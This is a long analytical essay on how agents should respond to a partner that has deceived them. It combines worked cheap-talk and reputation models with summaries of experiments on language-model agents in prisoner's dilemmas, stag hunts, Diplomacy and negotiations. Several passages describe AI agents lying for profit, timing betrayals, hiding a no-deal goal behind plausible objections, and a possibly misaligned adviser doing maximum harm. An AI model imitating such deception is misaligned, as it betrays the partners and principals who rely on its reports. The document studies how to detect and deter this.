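The experiment would compare three versions of one base model: one with no further training, one trained for honesty, and one rewarded for the supplier's profits. Each would report the shop's need in ordinary sentences at biases of 0, 4, 12, 25 and 50 crates, after being told that the shop knows the bias and will correct for it. The instructions would neither praise honesty nor demand the highest payoff. As in KnownLieBench, a neutral question beforehand would confirm that each version can state the need correctly. The reports at zero bias would show how often each version misstates the need with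 no motive to do so.

The receiver should be another agent that has to place an order, rather than a decoder that has already learned the sender's habits. The score would be how closely the orders follow the need.

If the orders stop following the need at 25 crates whichever version writes the reports, incentives decide what the agents tell each other. If the orders still follow the need when the honest version writes the reports, training decides, at least for an agent fresh from its developer. The experimenters could then reward the honest version for profit while the shops keep adjusting their corrections, and see how long its reports stay useful. They would also need to use current models, since the newest ones in the announcement and bargaining games were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

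## Should one lie end belief in a partner?

The supplier's agent reported a need for 80 crates, but customers bought only 40. The shop's agent must now decide how to treat next week's report. The harshest policy is to believe a partner until its first deviation and never again, which game theorists call a grim trigger. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) see this policy in the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me."

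There is a good case for ending belief after one lie. Permanent disbelief is the longest punishment a receiver can impose by ignoring messages, so it deters any lie that a shorter punishment would deter. With squared losses and a discount factor δ of 0.9, it keeps a supplier's agent exactly honest if the agent's bias is no more than 86 crates. Permanent disbelief can also be the right conclusion about the partner, because one false report is enough to identify an enemy if honest agents never make mistakes, as in Sobel's model.

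### What one false report reveals

Suppose the shop is equally likely to need 40 or 80 crates, and its agent is 90% sure that the supplier's agent is honest. An honest agent's reports are wrong 5% of the time. An opportunist's reports are wrong half the time, so they are uninformative.

Of 1,000 supplier agents like this one, 900 are honest, and 45 of those would send a false report in a given week. The other 100 are opportunists, and 50 of those would send one. After one false report, the chance that the agent is honest is therefore 45 in 95, or about 47%.

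That is a steep fall from 90%, but the next report is still worth reading. It will be right 95% of the time if the agent is honest and 50% of the time if it isn't, so overall it has a 71% chance of being right. A shop that ignored the report would be guessing. After a second false report in a row, trust drops to 8% and the next report is right only 54% of the time, so in this example it takes two false reports to make later ones nearly worthless.

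The result depends heavily on how often honest agents make mistakes. All the figures in this example are calculations, not published findings.

| Honest agent's error rate | Trust after one false report | Chance that the next report is right | True reports needed to restore 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 1% | 15% | 57% | 6 |
| 5% | 47% | 71% | 4 |
| 10% | 64% | 76% | 3 |
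| 20% | 78% | 73% | 2 |

Grim trigger fits the top row. The response to a false report should depend on how often an honest agent would make the same mistake. Any honest agent can misjudge demand, but it is much less likely to report a delivery it never sent, unless it is prone to confabulate.

The direction of the report matters too. Suppose opportunists always say "80" because they want a large order. A false "80" then cuts trust to 31%, since honest agents make only half of their errors in that direction. The next "80" is right 58% of the time. But a report of "40" can only come from an honest agent, so it is still right 95% of the time. A shop that ignored every report after the lie would lose that reliable information.

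### How an opportunist earns trust back

Each true report multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After the false report, four true reports raise trust from 47% to 63%, 76%, 86% and then 92%, which is higher than it was before the false report.

This assumes that opportunists stay wrong half the time, but an opportunist that wants its reputation back will be more careful. If it is right 80% of the time while it rebuilds, the shop needs 14 true reports in a row. If it is as accurate as an honest agent, the shop cannot tell the two apart, however many true reports it receives.

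Bénabou and Laroque studied this problem in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*. As Morris summarizes their result, a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Its lies can pass for honest errors. In the shop example, an opportunist could lie every fifth week and be accurate in between. If the shop's agent kept using the factor of 1.9, its trust would never fall below 47% and would rise gradually over the years.

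Bénabou and Laroque conclude that insiders' trading may need to be restricted when outsiders can't easily verify whether an insider is truthful. Restrictions reduce what an insider can gain from a lie, so the public doesn't have to work out who is lying. A shop could similarly limit how much it orders on the supplier's word alone.

People also confuse accuracy with honesty. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) found in a laboratory experiment that evaluators overreacted to whether a message turned out to be correct, as if every correct message were truthful. But this mistake gave reporters less reason to misreport.

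### Stakes decide whether to act

A 71% chance of being right is enough for some decisions and not for others. Suppose the shop would normally order 40 crates and the agent reports 80. The extra 40 crates will earn £400 if customers want them. At 71%, the larger order is worthwhile if the shop would lose less than about £1,000 on crates that customers don't want. Before the false report, the limit was about £3,800, and after a second one it would be about £460. The shop's agent might sensibly follow the report for sliced bread but ignore it for fresh strawberries, because the shop would lose more on unsold strawberries.

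If the shop can order any amount between 40 and 80 crates, it can act on partial belief in a report. When its loss grows with the square of the gap between order and need, it should order its best estimate of the need. After a report of "80", that estimate is 76 crates if the agent has a clean record, 69 after one false report and 61 after two. A shop that ignored the report would order 60.

### How long disbelief has to last

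These calculations treat a false report only as evidence about the partner. The shop's agent may also want to discourage further lies, which it can do by ignoring reports even when it has some reason to believe them.

In the model where the need can be anything from 0 to 100 crates and the shop always learns the truth afterwards, being ignored for a week means a loss of 833 squared crates for the supplier. With δ at 0.9, the agent counts next week's loss as 750. A lie gains at most 625 when the bias is 25 crates (b = 0.25), so the threat of one ignored week is enough to deter it. At 50 crates (b = 0.5), a lie gains up to 2,500. The agent counts three ignored weeks as a loss of about 2,030 and four as about 2,580, so the shop needs to threaten four. After those weeks, the shop can go back to believing every report, because the agent will face the same choice with the same possible losses.

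A nearly aligned partner needs even less punishment. At a bias of 4 crates, the agents could spend one week using only the four ranges that would be credible even if they never dealt with each other again. The supplier would lose 132, which its agent counts as 119, while the lie gained only 16.

Suppose an honest agent sends a false report in 5% of weeks and the shop can't tell these errors from lies. The shop then punishes honest agents too. The table is again calculated for this example, with δ at 0.9, and leaves out the direct losses from the errors.

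| Weeks of disbelief after a false report | Largest bias deterred without errors, in crates | Largest bias deterred with 5% errors | Value of talk lost to punishing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 26 | 4% |
| 4 | 50 | 46 | 13% |
| 6 | 59 | 52 | 17% |
| All | 86 | 70 | 31% |

Errors make deterrence harder, because an agent that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by lying. At a bias of 50 crates, the shop needs six weeks of disbelief instead of four. Permanent disbelief deters the most, but the shop would stop believing half of all honest agents within 14 weeks, and would still believe only 7% of them after a year.

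Ending belief after one false report would also make honest agents say less. For example, an agent might want exactly what the shop wants and normally be 95% sure whether the need is 40 or 80. In a week when it is less sure, it can say so or keep quiet without penalty. If one false report would end belief in it for good, it does best to keep quiet whenever it is less than about 87% sure. If a false report would only get it ignored for one week, it does best to speak up once it is 64% sure. This agent has a reason to withhold good information simply because it might be wrong, whereas Morris's honest advisers shade their reports to avoid looking biased.

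### Trust that breaks down and recovers

Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, calculate how much honest errors reduce the payoff of a seller who meets a new customer each time. A third of the goods are high quality, and customers should buy only those. The seller gains 1 from every sale. Each buyer leaves a public review, which matches the true quality with probability p.

To keep the seller honest, a bad review must be followed by enough disbelief to reduce the seller's payoff by 1/p. A seller who recommends a poor product gets a bad review with probability p, so the expected penalty is 1, which cancels the gain from recommending it. But honest sellers also get bad reviews on a fraction 1 − p of their sales. Their average payoff falls from ⅓ to (2p − 1)/(3p), a loss of 5% when reviews are right 95% of the time and 25% when they are right 80% of the time. With δ at 0.9,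 the penalty requires five rounds of disbelief after each bad review in the first case and eight in the second.

So noise has opposite effects on the two reasons for disbelief. When honest partners seem to fail more often, a single failure reveals less about a partner, but punishment has to last longer to deter dishonest ones. An agent that only updates its beliefs may therefore forgive too quickly to deter anyone, while one that punishes enough to deter will sometimes ignore partners it still thinks are probably honest.

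Punishment can recur even when everyone eventually learns the truth. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016), an earlier draft, describes a construction firm that proposes a project to each new mayor. One project in three is good for the city, but the firm wants all of them approved. If δ is above 0.75, the threat of permanent disbelief keeps the firm completely honest. The mayors never have to carry out the threat, because nobody in this example mistakes the truth for a lie.

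The firm would rather recommend every good project and half of the bad ones. Mayors would be just barely willing to follow its recommendations, and it would win approval two-thirds of the time. But like Pei's senders, the firm will mix lies and truth only if lying brings no net gain, so the mayors must disbelieve it for long enough after each lie to cancel the gain. Best and Quigley call the resulting pattern trust cycles. With δ at 0.9, each spell of disbelief lasts almost four terms, and the firm lies on average once in every three terms of trust, so the mayors would ignore it more than half the time. The firm would do no better than by always telling the truth, and the mayors would gain nothing from its advice.

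The problem arises partly because receivers react to each lie separately. In the 2017 draft, Best and Quigley propose a rating service that monitors a seller over a long period, then runs a statistical test. Sellers who pass keep a good rating, and those who fail get a bad one for a fixed time, during which customers ignore them. Customers see only the rating and don't know when the next test is due. If they knew, they would stop listening when a seller could most safely lie. *Persuasion for the long run*, the published version, states the more general result in its abstract that full public records often lead to wasteful punishment even when everyone can check accuracy perfectly, while coarse summaries can avoid it.

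A long test separates errors from lies much better than a single report does. Suppose the shop's agent stops listening only after 12 false reports in 100. An honest agent with a 5% error rate would fail this test less than once in 200 tries. An agent that also lied in a tenth of all weeks would fail about four times in five. However, an agent that knew the limit could safely tell about half a dozen lies.

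Some evidence suggests that summaries work. In 2002, the US brokers' association NASD made its members publish how their recommendations divided between "buy" and other advice. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and Best and Quigley cite evidence that share prices then responded more strongly to them.

### A threat that both sides would rather drop

A threat works only if the agent being threatened expects the other side to carry it out. When the shop ignores the supplier's agent, the shop loses 833 squared crates a week too. After lying, the supplier's agent could admit it and suggest a fresh start, and both firms would gain by agreeing. If the agent expects the shop to accept, the threat of being ignored gives it little reason to avoid lying.

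Kivinen and Kuzmics compare grim trigger, in which one lie ends belief permanently, to a parent's threat never to believe a child again. They ask which arrangements survive when the two sides can renegotiate. Under the definition they use, an arrangement is renegotiation-proof if the agents can never reach a point where both would be better off switching to another point in the same arrangement. Grim trigger fails this test because, once disbelief begins, both would rather go back to the start.

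A punishment will last only if the shop does at least as well during it as in normal weeks. If the supplier's agent normally tells the exact truth and the shop orders exactly what it needs, the shop already does as well as it can. Its only equally good response to a lie is to carry on as before, so the agent can lie again.

Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that this not only rules out perfect honesty with full belief but also keeps the shop's average payoff at least a fixed amount below what full information would give it, however patient the agents are. The proof requires only that the agents' interests conflict slightly and that each level of need has its own single best order. In the best arrangements, the agents compromise on the order itself. In normal weeks the shop gives the supplier part of what it wants, so that the shop has something to take away.

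The simplest case has two levels of need. Suppose the need is low in two weeks out of three, the shop gains 1 when its order is right, and the supplier gains 1 from every large order. If the shop ignores the agent, it always orders the small amount, so it averages ⅔ and the supplier gets nothing. If the agent were always honest and the shop always believed it, the shop would average 1 and the supplier ⅓.

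The best renegotiation-proof arrangement for patient agents comes as close as we like to this:

| Phase | What the supplier's agent does | What the shop does | Shop's average | Supplier's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tells the truth | Follows the report ¾ of the time, otherwise places a large order | 5/6 | ½ |
| After the supplier lies | Tells the truth | Follows the report half the time, otherwise places a small order | 5/6 | 1/6 |

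The shop averages the same in both phases, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. The punished agent keeps telling the truth because that is how it gets back to the normal phase. If it claimed "high" every week, it would get large orders half the time, which is no better than its normal payoff. The shop still benefits from the honest reports, but half the time it uses them to place the order the supplier least wants. If the shop breaks the arrangement, a third phase begins in which the supplier's agent sometimes claims "high" regardless of the truth and the shop has to go along with it.

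Those small orders look just like the ones a shop would place if it had stopped listening. But the shop still follows the other half of the reports, so it loses nothing from the punishment.

With a continuous scale and squared losses, the shop normally orders a little more than it needs. After a lie, it stops adding the extra crates and caps its orders. The figures below are for very patient agents and come from solving Kivinen and Kuzmics's conditions. The shop can get as close to these figures as it likes but can't do better.

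| Bias, in crates | Extra crates in normal weeks | Cap on orders after a lie | Shop's loss in either phase, in squared crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 91 | 2 |
| 25 | 6.1 | 78 | 38 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 71 | 84 |
| Extremely large | 13.0 | 63 | 169 |

When the supplier's bias is 25 crates, the shop's gain from dropping the 6 extra crates cancels its loss from capping orders at 78. The supplier's loss more than doubles, from 356 to 789. If the shop ignored every message, the supplier's loss would rise to 1,458, but the shop's own loss would also rise, from 38 to 833. Even with an extremely biased supplier, the shop's loss is about a fifth of what it would be if it ignored all messages.

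The argument assumes that a lie reveals nothing new about the sender's motives. If the shop has just discovered that it is dealing with an enemy, it doesn't want a fresh start, so permanent disbelief is credible. The model also assumes that the receiver has no other source of information, as in Kivinen and Kuzmics's example of a politician who can't dismiss a long-serving official. An owner might also write grim trigger into its agent's instructions and forbid any renegotiation, which would make the threat believable if the other side could verify it. But the owner would then be stuck with permanent disbelief even after an honest mistake.

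### Limiting how far a doubtful partner can move the decision

A cap on orders lets ordinary reports through and blocks the ones that could do the most harm. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, arrive at a similar rule from a different starting point. They consider someone who consults an adviser, such as an AI system, that has a known probability of being aligned and reports truthfully if it is. If it isn't aligned, they assume it tries to do as much damage as possible.

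The best protection is called a trust region, a set of reports that the receiver takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the receiver acts as though the adviser had sent a report on the region's edge. When there are only two possible states, the region is a range of probabilities around the receiver's own starting estimate.

Suppose the supplier's agent reports the chance that the shop will need 80 crates instead of 40. The next table combines Dworczak and Smolin's equations with the levels of trust from the earlier example. It assumes squared losses and honest forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Their model doesn't cover how trust changes after a lie, so the table is only an illustration.

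| Stage | Trust | Forecasts taken at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Before any false report | 90% | 24% to 76% |
| After one false report | 47% | none |
| After one true report | 63% | 43% to 57% |
| After two | 76% | 35% to 65% |
| After four | 92% | 21% to 79% |

At 90% trust, the shop would treat a forecast of 95% as 76%. As trust returns, the agent gradually regains influence.

After the false report, however, the shop ignores the agent completely under this rule, whereas the earlier calculation put the agent's next report at 71% accurate. The results differ because the earlier calculation assumed that a dishonest agent was no better than a coin toss, while this rule assumes that it does the most harm it can. When trust is below 50%, a dishonest agent can lie often enough to cancel out everything that honest agents would convey. The worst-case assumption is too pessimistic for a partially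 aligned supplier, which also loses when the order is badly wrong. It better suits a newly discovered agent of a competitor.

The 50% threshold applies to yes-or-no questions. If the shop could need any of four amounts and an aligned adviser would know which, advice is worth having when the chance that the adviser is aligned is above 25%. A hostile adviser has to spread its lies over the three false answers to make its reports uninformative, and this fails if reports are true more than a quarter of the time. Asking for an amount instead of a yes or no could therefore keep a doubtful partner useful for longer.

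### Ignoring a partner and refusing to deal with it

Agents should decide separately whether to believe a partner and whether to cooperate with it, because a partner can be unreliable in one way and not in the other. If a supplier's agent confabulates, a shop should discount what it says and order on its own estimate, but has no reason to stop buying the supplier's fruit. Another supplier might give accurate forecasts but drop out of joint promotions whenever something better comes along. The shop can keep using those forecasts while asking for a deposit before the next promotion, pulling out of it, or taking its business elsewhere.

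A receiver never benefits in the week it carries out a threat to ignore useful information, but an agent can benefit from carrying out a threat to withhold cooperation. Kivinen and Kuzmics point out that a renegotiation-proof arrangement can sustain full cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a supplier and a shop gain 3 each when both pay for a promotion and 1 each when neither does. If only one pays, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. The supplier promises to pay and doesn't. In the next round it must pay alone, and after that both go back to paying. The shop gets 4 in the punishment round instead of 3, so it won't agree to skip it. The supplier gains 1 by breaking its promise and loses 3 a round later, so it does better by keeping the promise if δ, the weight it gives the next round's payoff relative to this one's, is above ⅓. The same condition makes it willing to accept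 the punishment, since refusing would gain it 1 now but it would still have to pay alone in the following round.

Leaving for another supplier is an equally credible threat if the other supplier is just as good. If it isn't, the shop gives up whatever made the first one worth dealing with, which may be worth far more than its forecasts. After a single false report with an innocent explanation, refusing to trade is therefore usually a much worse mistake than disbelieving the supplier for a week or two.

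### When permanent disbelief is right

Permanent disbelief is best justified when an honest partner would almost never send the message in question and the sender's motives make its other messages worthless too. Suppose the supplier's agent passes on sales figures that it has altered, and the shop's agent finds the signed originals. An honest error would hardly ever look like that. If the supplier's bias is 25 crates or more and the shop can't reward or punish it in future weeks, its unsupported claims were already worthless.

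The shop should also have another source that is nearly as good. It then loses little by disbelieving the supplier's agent, so it won't be tempted to relent, and the agent knows that. Without such a source, deterrence is the only reason to make disbelief permanent. With 5% honest errors and δ at 0.9, deterrence favors permanent disbelief over six weeks of it only if the bias is above 52 crates, and even then a longer fixed period may be enough.

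Whatever made the agent dishonest also has to last, so proof that the supplier has replaced the model is a reason to reconsider.

The shop's agent can keep comparing reports with sales while it ignores them, which takes almost no effort. But it should give little weight to a good record from that period, because an opportunist loses nothing by telling the truth when nobody acts on its reports. To find out whether the partner has changed, the shop has to let the reports influence some orders again. Those orders need to be large enough to make a lie worthwhile but small enough that the shop can afford the loss.

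## How AI agents treat a partner that has deceived them

In theory, how long a receiver should distrust a partner depends on how often honest partners make the same mistake and how much is at stake in the next decision. In experiments, AI agents' reactions have often depended more on which model they run on than on these factors. Some agents never cooperate again after one betrayal, while others keep cooperating with a partner that exploits them every round.

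### GPT-4 after one defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. Each player got 8 points a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got 0. After the program's single defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It reacted in much the same way when the researchers reordered or renamed the options. They also tried new cover stories and longer games in the published version (2025).

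This looks like grim trigger, but GPT-4 also earned more points by defecting. The program cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so nine rounds of defection earned 90 points, while nine rounds of cooperation would have earned 72. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection is the equilibrium when both sides know how many rounds remain. Forgiving would have earned more against a partner that copied GPT-4's previous move, because the two could have returned to 8 points each a round. When the partner never retaliates, it is impossible to tell whether an agent that keeps defecting is refusing to forgive or taking advantage.

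In one variation, the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round. Defecting would still have earned more, so the possibility of an honest error seems to have affected its choice, consistent with the theory. GPT-4 may also have taken the sentence as a hint to forgive.

*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reports a similar reaction from GPT agents instructed to care about fairness. Two of these agents cooperated with each other nearly all the time. But after a round in which one cooperated and its opponent defected, the agent that had cooperated did so again only about 2% of the time.

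### Cutting off and punishing in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) had already compared two responses to broken promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make agreements before each turn and can break them. The agents, which were not language models, had learned the game by imitating people and then by trial and error. They negotiated through simple contracts about the next turn. Agents that could make contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. Agents that broke contracts whenever it looked profitable won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them.

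The researchers built two kinds of agent to resist partners that break contracts. After a partner first broke a contract, one kind ignored that partner's proposals for the rest of the game. The other kind retaliated by choosing moves that raised its own chance of winning and lowered that partner's.

Ignoring contract-breakers greatly reduced their advantage, but they could still win more often when few players ignored them. Fighting back worked better. When the players who fought back outnumbered the contract-breakers, each contract-breaker won much less often than each player who fought back.

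Kramár and colleagues then tuned a contract-breaker to choose the best moment for betrayal against six punishers. The threat of punishment led it to keep between 99.7% and 99.8% of its contracts. It broke one only when the gain was large and the other players had little strength left to retaliate. Under one set of negotiating rules, this happened at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It still won between 1.0% and 1.7% more often than the punishers.

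Punishing another agent also reduces the punisher's own chances of success. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is only close to an equilibrium, because its members have some incentive to stop punishing. A designer can make an agent keep punishing by fixing its behaviour, but an agent that continues to learn might stop.

### A partner that always promises and always defects

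In the stag hunt, one-word messages had raised cooperation among four language models from 0% to 96.7%. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested what happens when one of the four players is a deceiver. In computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. The deceiver in this test was a short program that said "stag" every round and then hunted hare.

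If all four players hunt stag, each gets 10. A player that hunts hare always gets 3, and a player that hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare gets 0. Each game lasted five rounds, and the players saw every earlier message, move and payoff. In the main line-up, the four players were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and in each game the program replaced one of them at random. The models were prompted to maximize their own scores. The table shows how often the players other than the deceivers hunted stag, over 20 games of each kind.

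| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deceiver | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One that always defects | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two that always defect | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One that defects half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

In games with one constant deceiver, average cooperation fell from 98% to 43% after a single betrayal, but models reacted very differently. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in every game where they faced the deceiver (13 of 13 and 19 of 19), while Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13.

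The deceiver always hunted hare, so its partner earned nothing by hunting stag. The models that gave up on stag averaged 2.42 a round, while Qwen and Llama, which kept trying, averaged 0.45. An agent that hunts stag once and then hare four times averages 2.4, so the models that gave up did almost exactly that. An average of 0.45 means that Qwen and Llama hunted stag about 85% of the time.

El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents detect the betrayal within one round and that many cooperate anyway. Judging by their written reasoning, Qwen and Llama often didn't take the betrayal into account. Across all the experiments, including those without a deceiver, they mentioned betrayal in only 16% to 21% of their reasoning, compared with 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the fifth round of one game, after four failed hunts, Qwen noted that one player had consistently hunted hare,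 but suggested that the repeated cooperative messages might be a sign of growing trust and hunted stag again. Qwen seems to have believed the messages over the player's record rather than forgiven the betrayal.

The split between quitters and persisters is less firm for some other models. El Mir and colleagues call a model defection-prone if it switches for good in more than half of its games, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. GPT-4o was defection-prone in two other four-player line-ups, where it switched in 13 of 13 games and 14 of 14, but cooperation-persistent in groups of five and six, where it switched in 5 of 11 and 5 of 16.

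The way the researchers counted may be part of the explanation. The four-player figures include 12 games in which GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had deceived it. The larger groups also contained different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 17 out of 17 in a group of four to 8 out of 14 in a group of six, just enough to keep its label. A firm could not safely use a label from one group to predict how GPT-4o or Claude would react to a lie in another.

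The models also withdrew when nobody had deceived them. El Mir and colleagues let each player see only its two neighbours' messages. When the prompt explained this, all four players hunted stag together in 5% of rounds, compared with 100% when the prompt didn't mention it. The explanatory prompt also asked the models to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, which invites suspicion. Even when every message was visible, groups cooperated in 70% of rounds under one prompt and 100% under the other. How much these models trust each other therefore depends on their instructions as well as on what their partners do.

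### When the deceiver defects half the time

El Mir and colleagues also tested a deceiver that said "stag" every round but hunted hare only half the time, at random. Since its message never changed, it didn't help predict the deceiver's next move. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that quitting for good was still a mistake for the group.

If the other two honest players hunt stag, an honest player who also hunts stag gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. Hunting hare yields only 3, so the honest players would do best to ignore the promise and keep hunting stag. If all three instead started by hunting stag and switched to hare for good at the first betrayal, they would average about 3.8 a round over the five rounds. That is better than the 3 they would get by never cooperating, but well below 5.

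The actual players averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they would have earned by always hunting hare. Some stopped hunting stag, and those that continued got nothing whenever anyone else hunted hare. An individual player was not necessarily wrong to stop, because hunting stag pays more than hunting hare only if each of the other two honest players hunts stag at least 77% of the time. By the second round that rate had fallen to 62%, at which hunting stag pays about 1.9 on average.

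The players also didn't know which kind of deceiver they faced. If an agent thinks that a constant deceiver and a random one are equally likely, then after one betrayal it should put the chance that the deceiver cooperates in the next round at one in six. Even if the others keep hunting stag, it should expect less than 2 points from joining them, so switching to hare is a sensible precaution. But it can still watch the deceiver, and if it quits for good, it makes no use of what it sees. Once it sees the deceiver hunt stag, it knows that this deceiver doesn't always defect, and it would gain from returning if the others returned too.

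### Knowing whom to distrust and acting on it

Agents can correctly identify a bad partner and still gain little from doing so. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) call this the trust–agreement gap in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. They had five agents negotiate over a project such as a drone-delivery service, with five issues to settle and four options for each. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted no deal and had instructions to hide this behind plausible objections. The same agents played 20 games, each with up to 15 proposals.

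After each game, the agents gave each other trust scores, which were the only thing they carried into the next game. Some agents received only the scores and a general definition, while others also received guidance on what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because the other models either agreed nearly every time anyway or often accepted deals worse than no deal.

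The agents were good at identifying the spoiler. In games with two hard bargainers, they ranked it below every honest party in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But scores without guidance never reliably raised the agreement rate. The next table shows Grok's agreement rates in games with one hard bargainer under three scoring methods.

| | Beta reputation rule | Fixed list of criteria | Model's own criteria |
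|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without guidance | 35.5% | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| Those same scores, with guidance | 66.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| New scores formed with guidance | 68.5% | 58.0% | 68.5% |

Agents without trust scores agreed 45.5% of the time, so the best results were 23 points higher. The middle row shows that the gain came from using the scores better, since the scores hadn't changed.

The guidance alone may also have helped. When Grok received it with random scores, agreement reached 55.5%. That 10-point rise could be chance, but if it is real, informative scores account for perhaps 13 of the 23 points. In games with two hard bargainers, Grok's gains over having no scores were smaller, at 9 to 12 points. Guidance did not reliably change how often Gemini agreed in those games, even though Gemini's scores were more accurate than Grok's.

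The voting rule explains why good scores didn't always lead to a deal. A deal could pass with one rejection, so the spoiler needed another agent to vote no to block it. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with two hard bargainers, the spoiler and one hard bargainer had rejected a proposal that suited every honest party. That bargainer usually knew who the spoiler was, but recognized in fewer than 1% of cases that its own vote would decide the result. With guidance, more agents reasoned that the spoiler would vote no regardless and that they should settle with the rest.

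Distrust also made agents less likely to accept offers that were better for them than no deal. They accepted such offers in 46% to 58% of cases when they trusted the proposer and in 19% to 42% when they didn't. The terms of a written offer are worth the same whoever proposes it, so some of these rejections look like refusals to deal with the proposer at all, when disbelieving its arguments would have been enough.

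### How the beta reputation rule works

The beta reputation rule, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002, is a simple way to turn a partner's record into a trust score. In Sarker and colleagues' version, the language model counts good and bad acts, such as keeping or breaking a commitment, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. If g is the accumulated good evidence and h the bad,

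trust = (g + 1) / (g + h + 2)

With no evidence, trust is 50%. After each game, the code multiplies the totals for good acts (g) and bad acts (h) by 0.9, so that old evidence fades. It then divides 1 point between them according to the share of good and bad acts in that game. For example, three kept promises and one broken one would add 0.75 to g and 0.25 to h.

Suppose a shop's agent updates its score weekly, and every week is either entirely good or entirely bad.

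| The supplier's record | g | h | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dealings yet | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Five good weeks | 4.10 | 0 | 84% |
| Then one bad week | 3.69 | 1 | 70% |
| Then one good week | 4.32 | 0.90 | 74% |
| Then six more good weeks | 6.98 | 0.48 | 84% |

One bad week lowers trust by 14 percentage points, and the supplier needs seven good weeks to recover them. The same bad week at the start would leave trust at 33%. Because old evidence fades, trust stays between 1/12 and 11/12, so this rule cannot produce permanent disbelief.

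That suits honest errors, but the rule ignores how serious a deception was and whether an honest partner could have made the same mistake. A forged sales record counts the same as a missed delivery. In the long run, a supplier that deceived the shop every fifth week and behaved well in between would keep its score between 71% and 78%, and Sarker and colleagues treat anything above 55% as high trust.

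In the experiment, the rule identified the spoiler in more than 89% of assessments with every model and type of guidance tested. It did so mainly by raising honest parties' scores to between 75% and 80%. The spoiler's score stayed near the starting value, at 42% to 51%, because the agents reported few bad acts by it. A spoiler with few reported bad acts can therefore be told apart from partners with good records, but it could look the same as a newcomer.

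### Apologies and compensation

A partner that has defected can apologize and also compensate the other agent for the harm. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, pairing each model with a copy of itself. The researchers told both agents how a round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each agent decided whether to apologize, saw what the other had said, and then chose its next move. In 480 of the 8,640 exchanges, an agent that apologized could also take over some of its partner's penalty points.

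Models could apologize without giving anything up, and what an apology predicted about cooperation depended on the model. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated in about 73% of cases if it had apologized and 41% if it hadn't. GPT and Gemini almost always apologized after exploiting a partner, and then cooperated at least 96% of the time. But after both sides had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologized (49% of cases) than if it didn't (94%).

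The results for apologies with compensation, after one agent had exploited the other, were:

| Model | Paid compensation | Payer then cooperated | Exploited partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

The most suggestive comparison is from Gemini. When it apologized without paying, it always cooperated afterwards, but its partner defected in 18 of 22 cases. When it paid, its partner always cooperated. This fits the idea that a costly signal is more credible than a free one. It doesn't prove that the payment caused the cooperation, because the agents chose when to pay. The size of the penalties also varied, which could have affected both the payment and the partner's reply. For Claude, both sides cooperated less often after a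 payment than after an apology alone.

Across these 480 exchanges, with or without compensation, exploited Mistral agents defected next in 98.3% of cases, Gemini in 65%, Claude in 46.7% and GPT in 3.3%. Some of these defections may have come from confusion about the game. After being exploited, Mistral apologized in all 30 of its games and encouraged both sides to choose the option that was actually defection, and Claude sometimes made the same mistake. Each exchange ended after one further move, so the study can't show whether the forgiving agents would have done better in the long run.

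### Reputations that outlast the role

A bad reputation is useful only if whatever caused the bad behaviour lasts. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied a case where the cause doesn't last. Agents running on GPT-5.1 played 188 games of Avalon, in which a good team tries to complete missions while a few secretly evil players try to sabotage them. The roles changed at random every game. In most games, the agents also kept notes on how each player had behaved, which they wrote after everyone's role was revealed.

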